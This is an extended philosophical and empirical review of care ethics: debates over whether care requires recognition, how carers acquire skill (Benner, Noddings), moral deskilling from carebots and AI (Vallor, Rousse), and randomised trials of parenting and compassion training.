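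A well-run institution can also make its staff more attentive. Lachman mentions hospitals that put up "No Pass Zone" signs to remind staff never to walk past a room where the patient's call light is on. In others, nurses go round every hour and ask patients what they need.

In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto (2010) lists seven warning signs that an institution is caring badly. The second column below illustrates them with an imaginary nursing home.

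| Warning sign | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| People think that misfortune causes the need for care | Managers see residents as unlucky exceptions and forget how much they rely on others themselves |
| The institution takes needs as given | Every new resident gets the same care plan |
| People treat care as a commodity, not a process | Families pay for a set number of baths, and nobody has time to talk |
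| The cared-for have no say because they lack expertise | Staff treat a complaint about bedtime as obstruction |
| People reduce care to hands-on work | An assistant takes the blame for a fall, and nobody asks who decided the staffing |
| Carers see the organisation's requirements as hindrances | Staff say that they look after residents in spite of the rules |
| Care work follows lines of class, caste, gender or race | Poorly paid women from minority groups do most of the washing and lifting |

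Tronto argues for these signs from theory and examples, and does not test whether institutions that show more of them give worse care. Some signs would probably be more useful to an inspector than others. An inspector could compare care plans or ask staff whether the rules get in their way, but the unequal division of care work is so common, as Tronto says, that it would do little to distinguish a bad home from a good one. It is still an injustice, though a single home can only partly correct it.

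She doubts that market methods would do better. Surveys treat patients as well-informed customers, and may leave out relatives who have seen much of the nursing. Competition can show that one provider is better than another, but all may be bad.

Some of Tronto's opponents would rather model institutions on families. She replies that families can leave a lot unsaid because their members usually know what the care is for, who can decide what, and how each person likes things done. Strangers in an institution have to work these matters out openly, and they will often disagree. She therefore wants institutions to have flatter hierarchies and a recognised place for arguing about needs. Home-care workers, for example, spend their days alone in separate households, where a client who has mislaid money may accuse them of stealing it. Tronto thinks they should meet during paid hours to compare such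 problems, and should have some say in the rules that govern their work.

More staff and better training would not solve every problem. Tronto describes a frail woman with osteoporosis who refuses to move into assisted living because the places near her do not allow pets, so she would have to give up her dog. The staff there might be kind and skilled, but they could not help her unless someone with the authority to do so changed the rule.

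## Checking how the help was received

When Mr Jones's nurse checks on him after his morphine dose is increased, she may find that his pain has eased, that it has not, or that he is now too drowsy to drink. She can then leave the dose alone, ring the physician again or help him drink. This takes responsiveness, the ability to attend to how the cared-for receives help and adjust it accordingly.

Tronto (2008), in *Defining Care*, an excerpt from *Moral Boundaries*, treats checking the response as a necessary part of caring, because until then the carers have only assumed that they identified the need correctly. Even if they were right, they may have met the need in a way that causes a new problem, as when a volunteer feeds a woman who would rather feed herself. They can find out only from the response. Sometimes the signs are simple, as when a tuned piano sounds good again or starving children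 look healthier after a few meals.

Tronto also wants carers to check how their help was received because people who need care are vulnerable to the power of those who give it. She therefore asks carers to stay alert to possible abuse, and to consider the other person's position as that person expresses it instead of imagining themselves in it.

Carers who look again also discover needs that nobody had noticed. Tronto says that when a child falls off his bicycle and skins his knee, the carer has to deal with more than scrapes and germs, because the child also needs to feel safe in the world. A father who has cleaned the knee may see that his son will not go near the bicycle and still needs help to feel safe.

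Some people cannot say how the help went. Tronto holds that care is incomplete until someone has met the need, but she does not require thanks, which a baby or a patient in a coma cannot give. In a 2013 passage quoted in Bennett's *Degrees of Care* (2023), she adds that when the person receiving care cannot respond, others in the setting may be able to judge how well the help worked. This is sensible, though they may have interests of their own. For example, the night staff of a nursing home might judge a sedative a success because the resident has stopped calling out.

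### The recognition claim

Other philosophers go further than Tronto and hold that an act or relation counts as care only if the cared-for recognises it as care. Bennett calls this the recognition claim, though he states it with "if and only if". If "recognises" meant merely "believes", his wording would make recognition enough for care as well as necessary, and a swindler would be caring for anyone he fooled into believing he cared. The philosophers Bennett criticises do not believe this, and his arguments are about whether recognition is necessary.

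Noddings gives a two-part condition. W and X are in a caring relation if and only if:

1. W cares for X, and
2. X recognises that W cares for X.

For W to care for X, W must be engrossed in X and put energy into X's needs and goals. X's recognition of that care can be much simpler. Noddings says that the cared-for responds "in some detectable manner", as an infant does by smiling and wriggling. In other passages that Bennett quotes, she also counts vigorous work on a project or "a general glow of well-being". If X does not perceive the care at all, Noddings concludes that the relation is not a caring one. W may have done nothing wrong, since X may be too paranoid for anyone's care to reach.

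*The Completion of Care* (Kittay, 2014) applies the claim to acts as well, treating "care" as what Gilbert Ryle called an achievement verb. Such a verb applies only when the action succeeds. A doctor can treat a patient who stays ill, but has cured him only if he gets well. Kittay thinks that caring, in the full moral sense, is like curing. Until the cared-for takes up the carer's actions as care, "they are not yet care". Her example is someone who waters a plant from a glass that turns out to contain vinegar. The plant dies, and Kittay expects people to agree that good intentions did not make this care. By the same reasoning, a person whose efforts the other never takes up may deserve praise for altruism or a good heart, but not as a carer.

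In a 2016 interview with Potma, *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, Kittay says she prefers "taking up" to "receiving" because "receiving" makes the cared-for sound passive. She recalls a time when Peggy, the carer for her disabled daughter, Sesha, was trying to get Sesha to do exercises a therapist had recommended. Sesha took no interest, and Peggy had to follow her eyes to understand that she was watching a leaf fall. Kittay thinks good carers do this, taking on the perspective of the particular person in front of them as far as they can.

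Kittay also argues that the cared-for has a duty to receive care graciously when the carer is competent and acts in good faith. This is a reasonable conclusion if the carer's success depends on the other person. But it is a lot to ask of a disabled man who has competent strangers in and out of his flat all day and might reasonably be tired of being gracious.

### Exhausted carers and unwanted help

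Noddings defends the recognition claim partly by describing what happens to carers who get no response. Parents of infants who cannot respond normally become worn down because nothing replaces the energy they keep giving. Teachers suffer in the same way when their students do not respond. Carers also use responses to monitor their efforts, and these responses are the intrinsic reward of caring. Noddings suggests that acknowledging what the cared-for contributes "may be the very heart of care theory".

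Anyone who has looked after somebody for long will recognise this. However, it shows that carers need responses to keep going, not that care without a response is not care. A mother who is worn out after months of tending a baby who never smiles has been worn out by caring for the baby. She has a strong claim on other people for rest and company, and they would be wrong to tell her that she has not yet cared for her child.

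Kittay worries most about help that people impose in the name of care. She calls this maternalism, which happens when carers assume they already know what is good for someone. If help is not care until the cared-for person takes it up, carers have to try to learn what that person wants and needs from their own perspective. Kittay admits that carers cannot always know this at the time, especially with children. A parent acts in the belief that "they will thank me later". Kittay says that if the children never do, perhaps what the parent did wasn't care.

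Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, replies that her requirement does not reliably distinguish good care from bad or protect effectively against paternalistic abuse. There are good reasons to doubt that it could. A teacher who decides what her students need and tells them they will thank her some day is already relying on their future endorsement, which nobody can check when she has to act. Some people raised by a controlling parent come to approve of the control. And refusing to classify unwanted help as care does not make things any better for the person it was forced on.

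Engster prefers an objective standard of good care. He bases it on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's theory of rational care and adds attentiveness, responsiveness and respect. With such a standard, a critic can say that a resident is getting bad care even if the resident is content. But the person applying the standard will often be the carer whose judgement is in doubt. The additions are therefore important, because under them a carer who is sure she knows what is good for someone still has to find out how that person is taking it.

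### Bennett's reply

Bennett agrees that the cared-for's response is important but objects to making recognition a necessary condition of care. Kittay counts Tronto as an ally, but Bennett denies that Tronto makes recognition necessary. On his reading, Tronto uses the response to find out whether the need has been met, how well, and whether there is now another need. She judges how good care is by how well all four phases fit together, and she treats a poor fit as a sign of a possible problem, not as proof that no care took place. Her example of a piano supports Bennett's reading, since a piano can respond to the tuner's work but cannot recognise anything.

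He argues against Noddings that the condition is too vague to guide a carer. If recognition can appear as thanks, a glow or hard work on a project, it is hard to say what would not count. A teacher who sees a student working hard cannot tell whether her care had anything to do with it. Noddings also accepts that people sometimes act as if they felt cared for when they do not, which she calls "ethical heroism". A carer who has made a sincere effort may therefore get a warm response and misread it.

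The ambiguity of responses such as smiles is a real difficulty for carers, but it does not refute Noddings. A condition can be met without anyone being able to tell, and carers who reject her claim that care requires recognition still have to interpret the same smiles. The vagueness is a bigger problem for the limits she places on the claim, because if a baby's wriggle counts as recognition, it is hard to see why a dog's could not. In *More than Humans*, Brelje (2023) disputes the view, which she attributes to both Noddings and Kittay, that animals and other non-human cared-fors cannot do their part.

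Bennett's case against Kittay is stronger. He thinks caring is more like treating than curing, because it is ongoing. A carer who has met today's needs usually has to stay alert for new ones. Even curing does not support the recognition claim, since a patient can be cured without knowing it. Bennett accepts that the vinegar example shows that good intentions are not enough when caring for a plant. But people can benefit from the intention itself. As Kittay observes, merely experiencing someone's wish to care for us can contribute to our flourishing. Besides, the plant would not have recognised water as care either, so at most the example shows that care has to do some good.

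Bennett proposes degrees of care. An act that meets some threshold is care, better acts are good care, and the best that anyone could have done in the circumstances is optimal care. Steyl had proposed something similar, calling care "good" when the carer acts as she ought and "ideal" when she also meets the need. Bennett prefers "optimal" to "ideal" because it does not suggest a perfect form of care that everyone is trying to copy. He also thinks Steyl misreads Noddings and Kittay as requiring the carer to meet the need. Both say that carers may have to refuse a request, so both require recognition instead.

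Treating caring as a matter of degree fits ordinary experience better than a yes-or-no test. If Sesha had ignored the exercises and Peggy had never noticed the leaf, it would be more useful to tell Peggy that she was caring for Sesha rather badly than that she was not caring for her at all, because Peggy would then have something to improve. But Bennett leaves open how to measure the degrees, or whether anyone should try. He also relies on a threshold, which is itself a yes-or-no test, without saying where it lies, though he thinks it would be easier to find in nursing than in parenthood. He is a little unfair to Noddings when he says that she leaves almost no room for degrees. In a passage he quotes, she says that unrecognised caring "has been only partly actualized", which implies that some caring is present.

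### Three questions about the same act

Much of this dispute is easier to follow if we ask separately whether the need was met, whether the person cared for experienced the help as care, and whether it was care. The last answer depends mainly on what the carer was trying to do, for whose sake and how competently, though philosophers disagree about how much it also depends on success.

Bennett imagines doctors who cure a patient's pneumonia while he remains in a coma. They have met his need and surely cared for him, though he has felt nothing. On Noddings's condition, however, they have no caring relation with him. Kittay told Potma that although an unconscious person cannot consciously take up care, the body can. But a body takes up an antibiotic by getting better. If that is enough, then "taking up" care means only benefiting from it, and no recognition is required. If the patient must also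 endorse the treatment when he wakes, then whether the doctors cared for him depends on whether he later wakes.

A teenager can recognise care and still refuse to call it that. Suppose a father takes the car keys from his daughter, who has been drinking at a party, and drives her home. She tells him he just wants to control her. He has kept her safe, but she does not feel cared for. If he did it for her sake, most people would say he was caring for her, whether or not she thanked him years later.

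He should still ask himself why she is so angry. Tronto observes that people often resent needing help and take it out on whoever helps them, so the anger may have little to do with whether he was right about the keys. But he may have shouted at her in front of her friends, or she may have discovered that he reads her messages. He could talk to her about it the next day, when she is sober, and handle the next party differently.

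Advanced dementia is a harder case because the person responds, but the meaning of the response is uncertain. A man takes his daughter for a stranger and hits out when she tries to wash him. She warms the room, begins with his hands and hums a tune he used to like, and he lets her carry on. He probably has no idea that she is caring for him, but she based every change on his responses. Noddings could count his calm as recognition, but then recognising care would mean little more than responding well to it. Kittay's story about the leaf helps the daughter more than the recognition claim does, since she too has to work out what the person in her care is attending to. She might also ask someone else to watch, because she is tired and wants the wash to be over, and could easily mistake his exhaustion for contentment.

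When the helper is anonymous, the cared-for may not know that anyone has helped. Tronto notes that office workers do not feel vulnerable to the janitor who cleans up after them each day, though they would if the cleaning stopped. Or suppose a woman learns that her neighbour cannot afford his heating and secretly pays the bill, and he assumes that the company made a mistake. Noddings can fairly say that they do not have a caring relation, since he does not know that she is involved, but it is much harder to accept that she has not cared for him. The recognition claim is therefore more plausible for caring relations than for acts of care. Secrecy does, however, make it difficult for her to check whether her help worked. If his boiler is also broken, she may never find out that he is still cold.

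In each of these cases someone gives care that the cared-for does not feel as care, at least at the time. People can also feel cared for when nobody cares. Suppose a man telephones a lonely widow every evening, asks about her hip and remembers the names of her grandchildren. She has not felt so well looked after in years. He is doing it to get at her savings. He has met some of her need for company, and she feels it as care, but he has no caring motive, so he is not caring for her. (Experiments in which people feel heard by a machine, which a later section describes, need the same distinction.)

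Noddings and Kittay can both explain what is wrong here, because Noddings also requires W to care for X, and Kittay requires carers to aim at the other person's flourishing for that person's own sake. The widow's case is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that recognition is necessary. It does show that feeling cared for is a poor test of whether someone cares, since anyone who relied on it would approve of the swindler and condemn the father who took the car keys.

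People confuse these questions partly because feeling cared for is often part of what a person needs. The boy with the skinned knee needs to feel safe, and his father has not finished until he does. The widow also needs somebody who minds what happens to her, and she wrongly believes she has found him. To find out whether he cares, her daughter should check the bank statements as well as ask her mother how she feels.

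## How caring abilities are learned and lost

People have to learn how to wash a frightened man with dementia, or how to tell a hungry cry from a tired one. Held thinks people can learn the sensitivity this takes, although some have more talent for it than others. In her view, learning it takes effort from both the learner and the people around them. For example, a boy finds out that his joke hurt his sister partly because she tells him and partly because he stops to listen.

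Held also wants people to examine the caring habits they grew up with. This requirement is too strict as a test of who has a caring motive, but it works better as advice about learning. A woman whose mother always hushed crying children will probably hush her own, and do it lovingly. Unless she asks at some point whether hushing helps them, she will pass on the habit with its faults.

### Noddings on moral education

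Noddings worked as a teacher and administrator in New Jersey schools from 1949 to 1972, and much of her philosophy is about classrooms. She thinks schools, like parents, should aim first to help children become people who care. If a student masters algebra but comes to hate algebra and his teacher, she would say the teacher has instructed him but failed to educate him. *Nel Noddings, the ethics of care and education* sets out the four means she recommends: modelling, dialogue, practice and confirmation.

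Modelling means showing students what care is by caring for them. If a girl gives a wrong answer in a mathematics lesson, Noddings would have the teacher ask how she reached it, rather than correct it and call on someone else, because the girl matters more than the answer. The rest of the class sees how to treat someone who has made a mistake.

Dialogue is open-ended talk, including talk about caring itself. Carers can learn from it how their efforts come across. Noddings wants schools to allow discussion of whatever seriously interests students, including God, sex, killing and hope. In lessons on religion, for example, students would read religious writings, listen to the music, and try to feel what believers feel without having to share the belief. She hopes that young people who have done this will refuse to kill one another. She accepts that some may lose their faith, and many parents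 would consider that a good reason to keep their children out of the lessons.

Noddings proposes that every student practice caring through regular unpaid service, as an apprentice in places like nursing homes, animal shelters and the school kitchen. Students would sometimes do work they are not good at. A boy who struggles with mathematics might help small children with their first numbers, and the best mathematician in the class might struggle to repair a chair. She thinks this would teach students to respect abilities they lack.

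Confirmation means attributing to someone the best motive that fits the facts. A teacher who catches a student passing answers to a friend might tell him she knows he wants to help, then explain why she cannot allow it. He learns that she sees a good motive in him and that he could act on it in a better way. She has to know him well to do this honestly, since a kind guess about a stranger may be just flattery. This is one reason Noddings would like teachers to keep the same class for three years. To the objection that some children would then have a bad teacher for three years, Noddings replies that nobody should accept a bad teacher for even one year.

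That reply is no help to a child who gets the bad teacher. The service scheme has a similar problem, because nursing home residents would have to put up with a succession of beginners. Still, practice is the hardest of the four to do without. Students who have only watched and discussed care have not yet had to decide what to do when a resident turns his face to the wall. (The next section covers the measured effects of training.)

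### What people learn from the work itself

Ruddick thinks the work of mothering shapes how mothers think. Their aims, such as keeping the child alive, lead them to ask questions that other people don't. A man who looks after a toddler for the first time soon begins to notice the stairs, sockets and hot drinks in a living room as dangers. He learns which of his precautions work by seeing how the child responds to them. On this view, anyone who takes on the work seriously can learn to think this way, whatever their sex.

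People probably learn less from being cared for. Kittay wants an ethics of care to take its standards from real caring, and thinks people know what good care is because they have received it. Lanoix (2015), in *Who Cares?*, points out that Kittay does not explain how people with this knowledge learn to care well. A man whose parents bathed him gently may know that infants should be bathed gently, but not how to hold a slippery one. If his parents were rough with him, he may not even know that bathing should be gentle.

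To fill this gap, Lanoix turns to the philosopher Paul Ricoeur. The carer starts from the goal of good care, works out norms that serve it, and then uses practical wisdom to apply them to the particular case. For example, a daughter who wants her father to live well might decide that nobody should wash him against his will, and then have to judge what to do on a morning when he cannot say yes or no. This method presupposes the practical wisdom she needs to acquire, though it is a sensible way to deliberate. She could also follow every step and still hurt his shoulder while taking off his shirt. Lanoix comes closer to an answer when she observes that people's readiness to help others needs nurture and the right social conditions. Ricoeur says little about how children develop this readiness.

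### From novice to expert nurse

The most detailed account of how carers become skilled comes from nursing. Patricia Benner, a professor of nursing, based it on a general model of skill devised by Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher. Benner explains in *Using the Dreyfus model of skill acquisition* that the brothers had studied chess players, air force pilots, and tank drivers and commanders.

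At each of the model's five stages, nurses see the same kind of situation differently. The table's description of novices follows NSW Health's *Benner's Stages of Clinical Competence* (2011), and the examples of the later stages come from nurses' own stories in Benner (2022), in *From Novice to Mastery-II*.

| Stage | How the nurse sees the situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | She has no experience of it, so she needs constant prompting and cannot use her own discretion | A student takes a temperature while someone talks her through it |
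| Advanced beginner | She sees a puzzle and looks for the right procedure, but cannot yet tell which facts matter most | A new nurse tries to carry out several doctors' orders without knowing what they are for |
| Competent | She sees what she has to plan, predict and control | A nurse goes home wondering what else she could have done |
| Proficient | She sees the situation as a whole, and the important facts stand out | A doctor doubts a blood test because he thinks the patient hasn't changed, but the nurse can see that he has |
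| Expert | She sees it as a whole, revises her view more readily, and acts as she thinks | A nurse hears fluid in a baby's lungs, the doctor says they are dry, and an X-ray proves the nurse right |

The expert in the last example had listened to the baby's lungs at midnight, and by two o'clock they sounded much worse. She got other nurses to listen and kept pressing the doctor for a drug to clear the fluid. When the baby deteriorated, she took another blood sample without waiting for an order. The baby recovered and went home.

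The Dreyfus model now has a stage beyond expertise, called mastery, in which people find better ways of doing what experts already do adequately. Benner has not studied mastery in nurses, but she thinks she has seen it in one intensive care unit, where a nurse changed the usual visiting practices for dying patients and encouraged relatives to lie beside them in bed if they wanted to.

Years of work do not make every nurse an expert. *Expertise in Nursing Practice*, by Benner, Tanner and Chesla, describes a six-year study of 130 hospital nurses, most of them in critical care. Among those with at least five years' experience, supervisors judged 44 to be experts and another 26 to give safe but less than exemplary care. Jane Rubin, who led the analysis of the second group, thought they did not know the distinctions expert nurses make between better and worse care. She recommended teaching them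 the specific aims of nursing rather than offering psychotherapy or general ethics courses.

Nurses who were bad at engaging with patients and families did not become experts either. Benner and her colleagues consider this engagement a skill in its own right, which nurses learn by experience. It includes knowing how close or distant to be with a frightened family. Ruddick's claim therefore needs qualifying, because people can do the work for years without learning to think as it requires.

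The study has several weaknesses. Supervisors picked the experts, and supervisors may favour nurses who sound confident. The researchers compared nurses with different amounts of experience instead of following the same nurses through the stages, and none of the nurses was a novice. They also relied heavily on stories. Benner and colleagues like stories partly because the teller knows how they end, but knowing the ending also makes it easy to remember a lucky guess as insight. When an interviewer asked the proficient nurse what had happened about the blood test, she answered, "I was right," but a nurse who had been just as sure and wrong might have picked a different story.

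*Benner and expertise in nursing* (1995) makes a broader critique, faulting both Benner's method and her interpretation of nursing, and arguing that she represents a retreat into tradition and authority. The danger is real, because if experts simply see what to do, a junior nurse who disagrees has nothing to argue with, and staff on a ward can mistake bad habits for wisdom. The baby's nurse did better because she could say what had changed since midnight, and other people could listen for themselves. Expert judgement deserves more trust when others can check it like this.

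Most people also progress less steadily than the stages may suggest. According to Nursology's *From Novice to Expert*, progress is circular, not linear. Ascension's *Beginner to Expert Developmental Strategies* (2021), a handout for nursing instructors, says that expertise in one aspect of practice does not carry over to all others. An expert intensive care nurse may be close to a novice at caring for her own father when he develops dementia.

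Much caring is harder to learn from than chess, because chess players find out fairly soon whether they have lost. A man whose mother always tells him she is fine could repeat the same mistake for ten years. Responsiveness therefore matters for learning as well as for the person receiving help, since carers who never check whether their help worked have little to learn from.

### Learning through the body

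Benner thinks that skilled nurses know more than they can put into words. The philosopher Maurice Hamington gives this idea a physical basis in *Embodied Care* (2004), drawing on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the social reformer Jane Addams. He argues that people hold much of their knowledge of caring in bodily habits, such as how they touch, stand and listen. A father learns how firmly to hold a wriggling infant by holding one. He can then use his imagination to extend this bodily knowledge to strangers, such as families he reads about who are sleeping in the cold.

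In later work, Hamington compares caring to improvised performance. Improvising actors rehearse a great deal, but they cannot rehearse the scene itself because it depends on what the other person does. The daughter who calmed her father by starting with his hands and humming a tune was improvising in this sense. She had washed him many times, but that morning she still had to find out what would work.

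This description fits washing, feeding and comforting well, and it helps with the gap in Kittay's account. People who have received good care may know how it feels, but they learn the habits of giving it only by repeating the movements and adjusting them to somebody else's body. The description fits less well when a nurse has to work out a safe dose of morphine. Habits can also be bad. An assistant who learned on a short-staffed ward to turn patients over briskly may keep doing it when she has plenty of time, and may not notice until somebody points it out.

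### Moral deskilling

If people learn to care mostly by doing it, they may lose the ability when they stop. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed this worry in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011). Carebots are robots built to help people who need care or keep them company. Vallor asked how they would affect carers, whereas philosophers had mostly asked how they would affect the people receiving care.

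She argues that caring for others has moral value for the people who do it, partly because it gives them practice in empathy and in reciprocity, the exchange of help between people who will all need it at some time. A man who leaves his mother's care to a machine is spared some hard evenings, but he also misses the chance to learn how to sit with someone who is frightened, and he may be less able to help his wife when she falls ill.

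Moral deskilling is the loss of a moral ability through lack of occasions to practise it. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), Vallor compares it with what happened to machinists and other skilled workers when factories automated their jobs. She doesn't conclude that people should refuse care robots, since a machine that takes on part of the burden might help an exhausted carer keep going.

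Vallor's case rests on a general view of how people acquire moral skills, not on measurements of carers before and after a machine arrived. Benner and colleagues warn that when hospital managers give nurses' tasks to less educated workers to save money, the nurses can lose their ability to "know the patient" and catch early signs of trouble. This supports Vallor's idea that people lose something when they hand over tasks, but here the tasks go to other people, so machines may pose no special danger. Vallor is also worried about a more lasting loss, whereas a nurse who has lost touch with one patient could probably get to know him again within a few shifts.

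Her comparison with machinists is also imperfect. A machinist whose factory automated his job might have had nowhere else to use his skill, but a man with a carebot at home still has friends, colleagues and perhaps children who need his care. Deskilling is a greater danger if machines take over many occasions for care at once, or do so while someone is still young and has not yet learned to care.

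### Rousse's four skills

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, extends the worry from looking after people to caring about anything at all. He starts from "human enfeeblement", the computer scientist Stuart Russell's name for the danger that people will hand over so much work to AI that they forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks it would be worse if they stopped being drawn into the world and fewer things mattered to them. He describes caring as a set of skills that people can cultivate, and sketches four of them. A woman whose father is growing forgetful might use them like this:

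- Receptivity is the capacity to be moved by something before working out why it matters. She notices that he has stopped telling jokes, and it bothers her.
- Linguistic articulation is the skill of turning a vague concern into words that other people can act on. She tells her brother that their father is afraid to be alone at night.
- Commitment under uncertainty means staking oneself on something without a guarantee. She asks her father to move in, although she cannot tell how this will change either of them.
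- Conscientious coordination means making requests and promises, keeping them, and repairing things when they go wrong. Her brother agrees to take alternate weekends, and she talks to him when he misses two.

People keep these skills only by using them. An AI assistant might spot the change in the father's messages, write to the brother, recommend a care home and arrange the visits. Each step would save the daughter trouble but also take away a chance to practise. Rousse judges an AI system by whether it removes such chances or helps people use them.

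He overstates the importance of articulation when he says that people who let AI draft their messages and arguments cut themselves off from the process that turns a concern into a commitment. In one of his own examples, the phrase "sexual harassment" helped women recognise what was happening to them at work and organise against it, though most of them did not coin the phrase. The daughter could likewise find that a suggested sentence expresses what she has been trying to say for weeks, as long as she checks that it is what she means.

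Rousse stresses that caring in this broad sense is morally neutral. Drug cartels care about their operations just as Médecins Sans Frontières does. He adds that to care ethically, people must also respect others' autonomy, be accountable to them and avoid dominating them. A cartel boss could have all four of Rousse's skills without wanting anyone's good for that person's own sake, so they don't replace the abilities Tronto matched with the phases of care. But it would be hard to look after anybody without some receptivity, since nothing about the other person would seem to call for attention.

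### Can relief from drudgery help people to care?

Much care work is tedious, and exhausted people tend to do it badly. If machines took over the laundry, the lifting and the forms, carers might have more time and patience for the people they look after. Held gives some support to this idea. She thinks caring weighs so heavily on daughters and mothers largely because society gives them too little help. An elderly parent who gets good care can be content with an occasional telephone call from a busy daughter, and children who are happy in day care still know that their parents love them.

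But Held is discussing social support in general, and whether a close relationship can survive it. Vallor asks whether people keep their caring abilities. A daughter who phones now and then may keep her father's affection without ever learning to tell when he is ill.

Which tasks people hand over also matters. Washing a patient is tedious, but that is often when a nurse sees the sore on his heel or hears that his son has stopped visiting. She learns much less from filling in his insurance forms. Carers benefit from the time saved only if they get to keep it. A nursing home that buys lifting machines may use them as a reason to employ fewer assistants.

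Both sides describe something that could happen, so the question needs evidence. Researchers could give some households a machine, give others the same number of hours of human help, give a third group neither, and follow all of them for several years. They would record what carers did with the time they saved. They would also occasionally test whether carers, without the extra help, noticed a need, met it, and could tell how the person they cared for had responded.

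If Vallor's worry is justified, the carers with machines should get worse at this over time, especially where the machine has done the watching and talking. If relief helps, they should be less tired, spend more time with the person they care for and do at least as well as before. Comparing them with the carers who have human help would show whether machines do any harm that human help does not.

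Such a trial would miss people who grew up with carebots and never learned to care. Researchers could compare young adults who helped look after a grandparent with those whose families left this to a carebot. But families who choose a carebot probably differ in other ways too, so a difference between the two groups would be hard to interpret.

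## What training studies have found

Many researchers have tested whether people can learn to care better, usually one ability at a time. In the best experiments, they randomly assign people to training or a comparison group, then test both groups. They report an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the effect size is 0.5, the average trained person does better than about 69 per cent of untrained people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

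### Teaching parents to read a child's signals

Psychologists at Leiden University developed the Video-feedback Intervention to promote Positive Parenting and Sensitive Discipline (VIPP-SD), one of the most thoroughly tested programmes for parents. A trained visitor comes to the home about six times, films the parent and child playing or eating, and goes through the film with the parent at the next visit. According to *Practitioner Review*, parents practise "speaking for the child", putting into words what the child on the screen seems to want or feel. The visitor also picks out moments when the child signals something, the parent responds, and the child reacts, so parents practise noticing, helping and checking together. The programme also teaches parents to set limits gently, for example by distracting a toddler or explaining a rule.

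The parenting programme VIPP-SD probably produces a modest improvement in how sensitively parents behave and set limits. *Improving parenting, child attachment, and externalizing behaviors*, by Van Ijzendoorn, Schuengel and colleagues, combined 25 randomised trials with more than 2,000 families and found an effect of about 0.37 on this behaviour. The team estimated that one family improves substantially for every five that take part. The people who scored the films did not know which parents had received the programme. However, small trials with disappointing results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the effect to about 0.22. Two members of the team had developed VIPP-SD, though trials that involved the developers did not find significantly larger effects than the others.

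In 11 of the trials, children also benefited by becoming more securely attached, with an effect size of about 0.47. This means roughly that they were more ready to use the parent as a source of comfort and a base for exploring. In nine trials there was no clear effect on aggressive or defiant behaviour.

It is less certain that children benefit because their parents become more sensitive. Trials in which parents improved more also tended to find larger gains in attachment, but with only 11 trials this could be chance. *Video-Feedback Interventions Focusing on the Mother–Child Relationship* describes an early trial with 81 mothers in which fewer children of trained mothers had serious behaviour problems, but neither the mothers' sensitivity nor the children's attachment explained the difference.

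Results for behaviour also vary between individual trials. *A Brief Home-Based Parenting Intervention to Reduce Behavior Problems in Young Children* found an effect of 0.20 in a trial of families with children aged one or two. For one child, an average improvement might mean a tantrum once or twice a week instead of every day. But in a Leiden trial reviewed in *Dyadic attachment-based therapies for infants and young children with mental health problems*, VIPP-SD did no better overall than a placebo. Children in stressed or quarrelling families became less hyperactive, but this result came only from a later analysis and needs a fresh test.

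The combined figures mix tests made soon after the programme with later ones, so they do not show how long the gains last. Researchers have followed families for longer after a similar programme, Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up, in which the visitor comments about once a minute on what the parent is doing. *Causal Effects of Enhanced Parenting on Resting-State Graph Properties of Adolescents* describes brain scans of the children eight years later. On one measure of how brain regions work together, they resembled children from low-risk families, while children whose parents had taken a comparison programme did not. This is good evidence of a lasting effect on the children, though it does not show that they still had a better relationship with their parents.

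A lasting relationship between carer and child may affect whether training helps. *Randomized Video-Feedback Intervention in Home-Based Childcare* tested a version of the programme with paid childminders. Whether the children's wellbeing improved depended on how much time they had spent with a carer they trusted. A nursery that trains its staff well but loses them every few months might therefore see little benefit.

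### Is caring one ability or several?

Parents in VIPP-SD practise several abilities at once, so the trials cannot show whether these abilities are separate. The ReSource Project, a nine-month study in Germany led by the neuroscientist Tania Singer, trained the abilities in separate three-month modules. Each module began with a three-day retreat, followed by weekly classes and daily practice at home.

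- In the Presence module, people practised attention by focusing on their breathing and on sensations in each part of the body.
- In the Affect module, they practised wishing themselves and others well. They also took turns with a partner to describe a difficult moment from the day and one they were grateful for, while the other listened in silence.
- In the Perspective module, they practised observing their own thoughts. They also described an event to a partner as one side of their personality might have experienced it, and the partner had to work out which side was speaking.

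In *Differential benefits of mental training types*, Trautwein, Kanske and colleagues (2020) compared the modules in 332 adults aged 20 to 55. Two groups began with Presence and then did the other two modules in opposite orders. A third group did only Affect, and a fourth took the tests without training. *Differential Effects of Attention-, Compassion-, and Socio-Cognitively Based Mental Practices* explains that the project told its teachers not to allude to compassion during Presence, to keep the modules distinct.

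In the attention test, participants reported which way an arrow pointed while other arrows distracted them. For the other two abilities, they watched short films of people describing distressing or ordinary events in their lives. They rated how much compassion they felt, which the researchers defined as care, warmth and benevolence, and answered questions about what the speaker was thinking or intending.

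| Module | Attention | Compassion | Working out what others think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | More accurate, but no faster | No gain | No gain |
| Affect | More accurate but slower, and only in people who had not done Presence | Largest gain | No gain |
| Perspective | No gain | Some gain, mainly when it came straight after Presence | Small and uncertain gain |

Three months of attention training did not make people more compassionate, so someone can improve at one of these abilities without improving at another. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, adds that people who readily share others' feelings are not especially good at working out what others are thinking, and vice versa. Singer also reports that only the Affect module increased altruistic behaviour.

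But the abilities are connected. The Affect module had a negligible effect on compassion in people who started with it, and a large one in people who had just finished Presence. It may be easier to learn compassion once you can keep your mind on one thing. The Perspective module also raised compassion somewhat, so people may also come to care about others by understanding them better.

There is only weak evidence that training helps adults infer what other people are thinking. After the Perspective module, people did better than those who had just completed the Affect module, but not clearly better than those who had only repeated the test. The effects were small, at 0.31 and 0.23 in the two groups. Singer's review lists this as a gain without mentioning that the evidence is uncertain.

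The Affect module raised compassion more than the Perspective module did for the ordinary films, but not for the distressing ones. Trautwein and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were not just trying to look good, since they would then have raised their ratings most for the speakers who were suffering. That is reasonable, but the result may mean that participants learned to feel warmly towards everyone, which would not help a carer notice who needs something.

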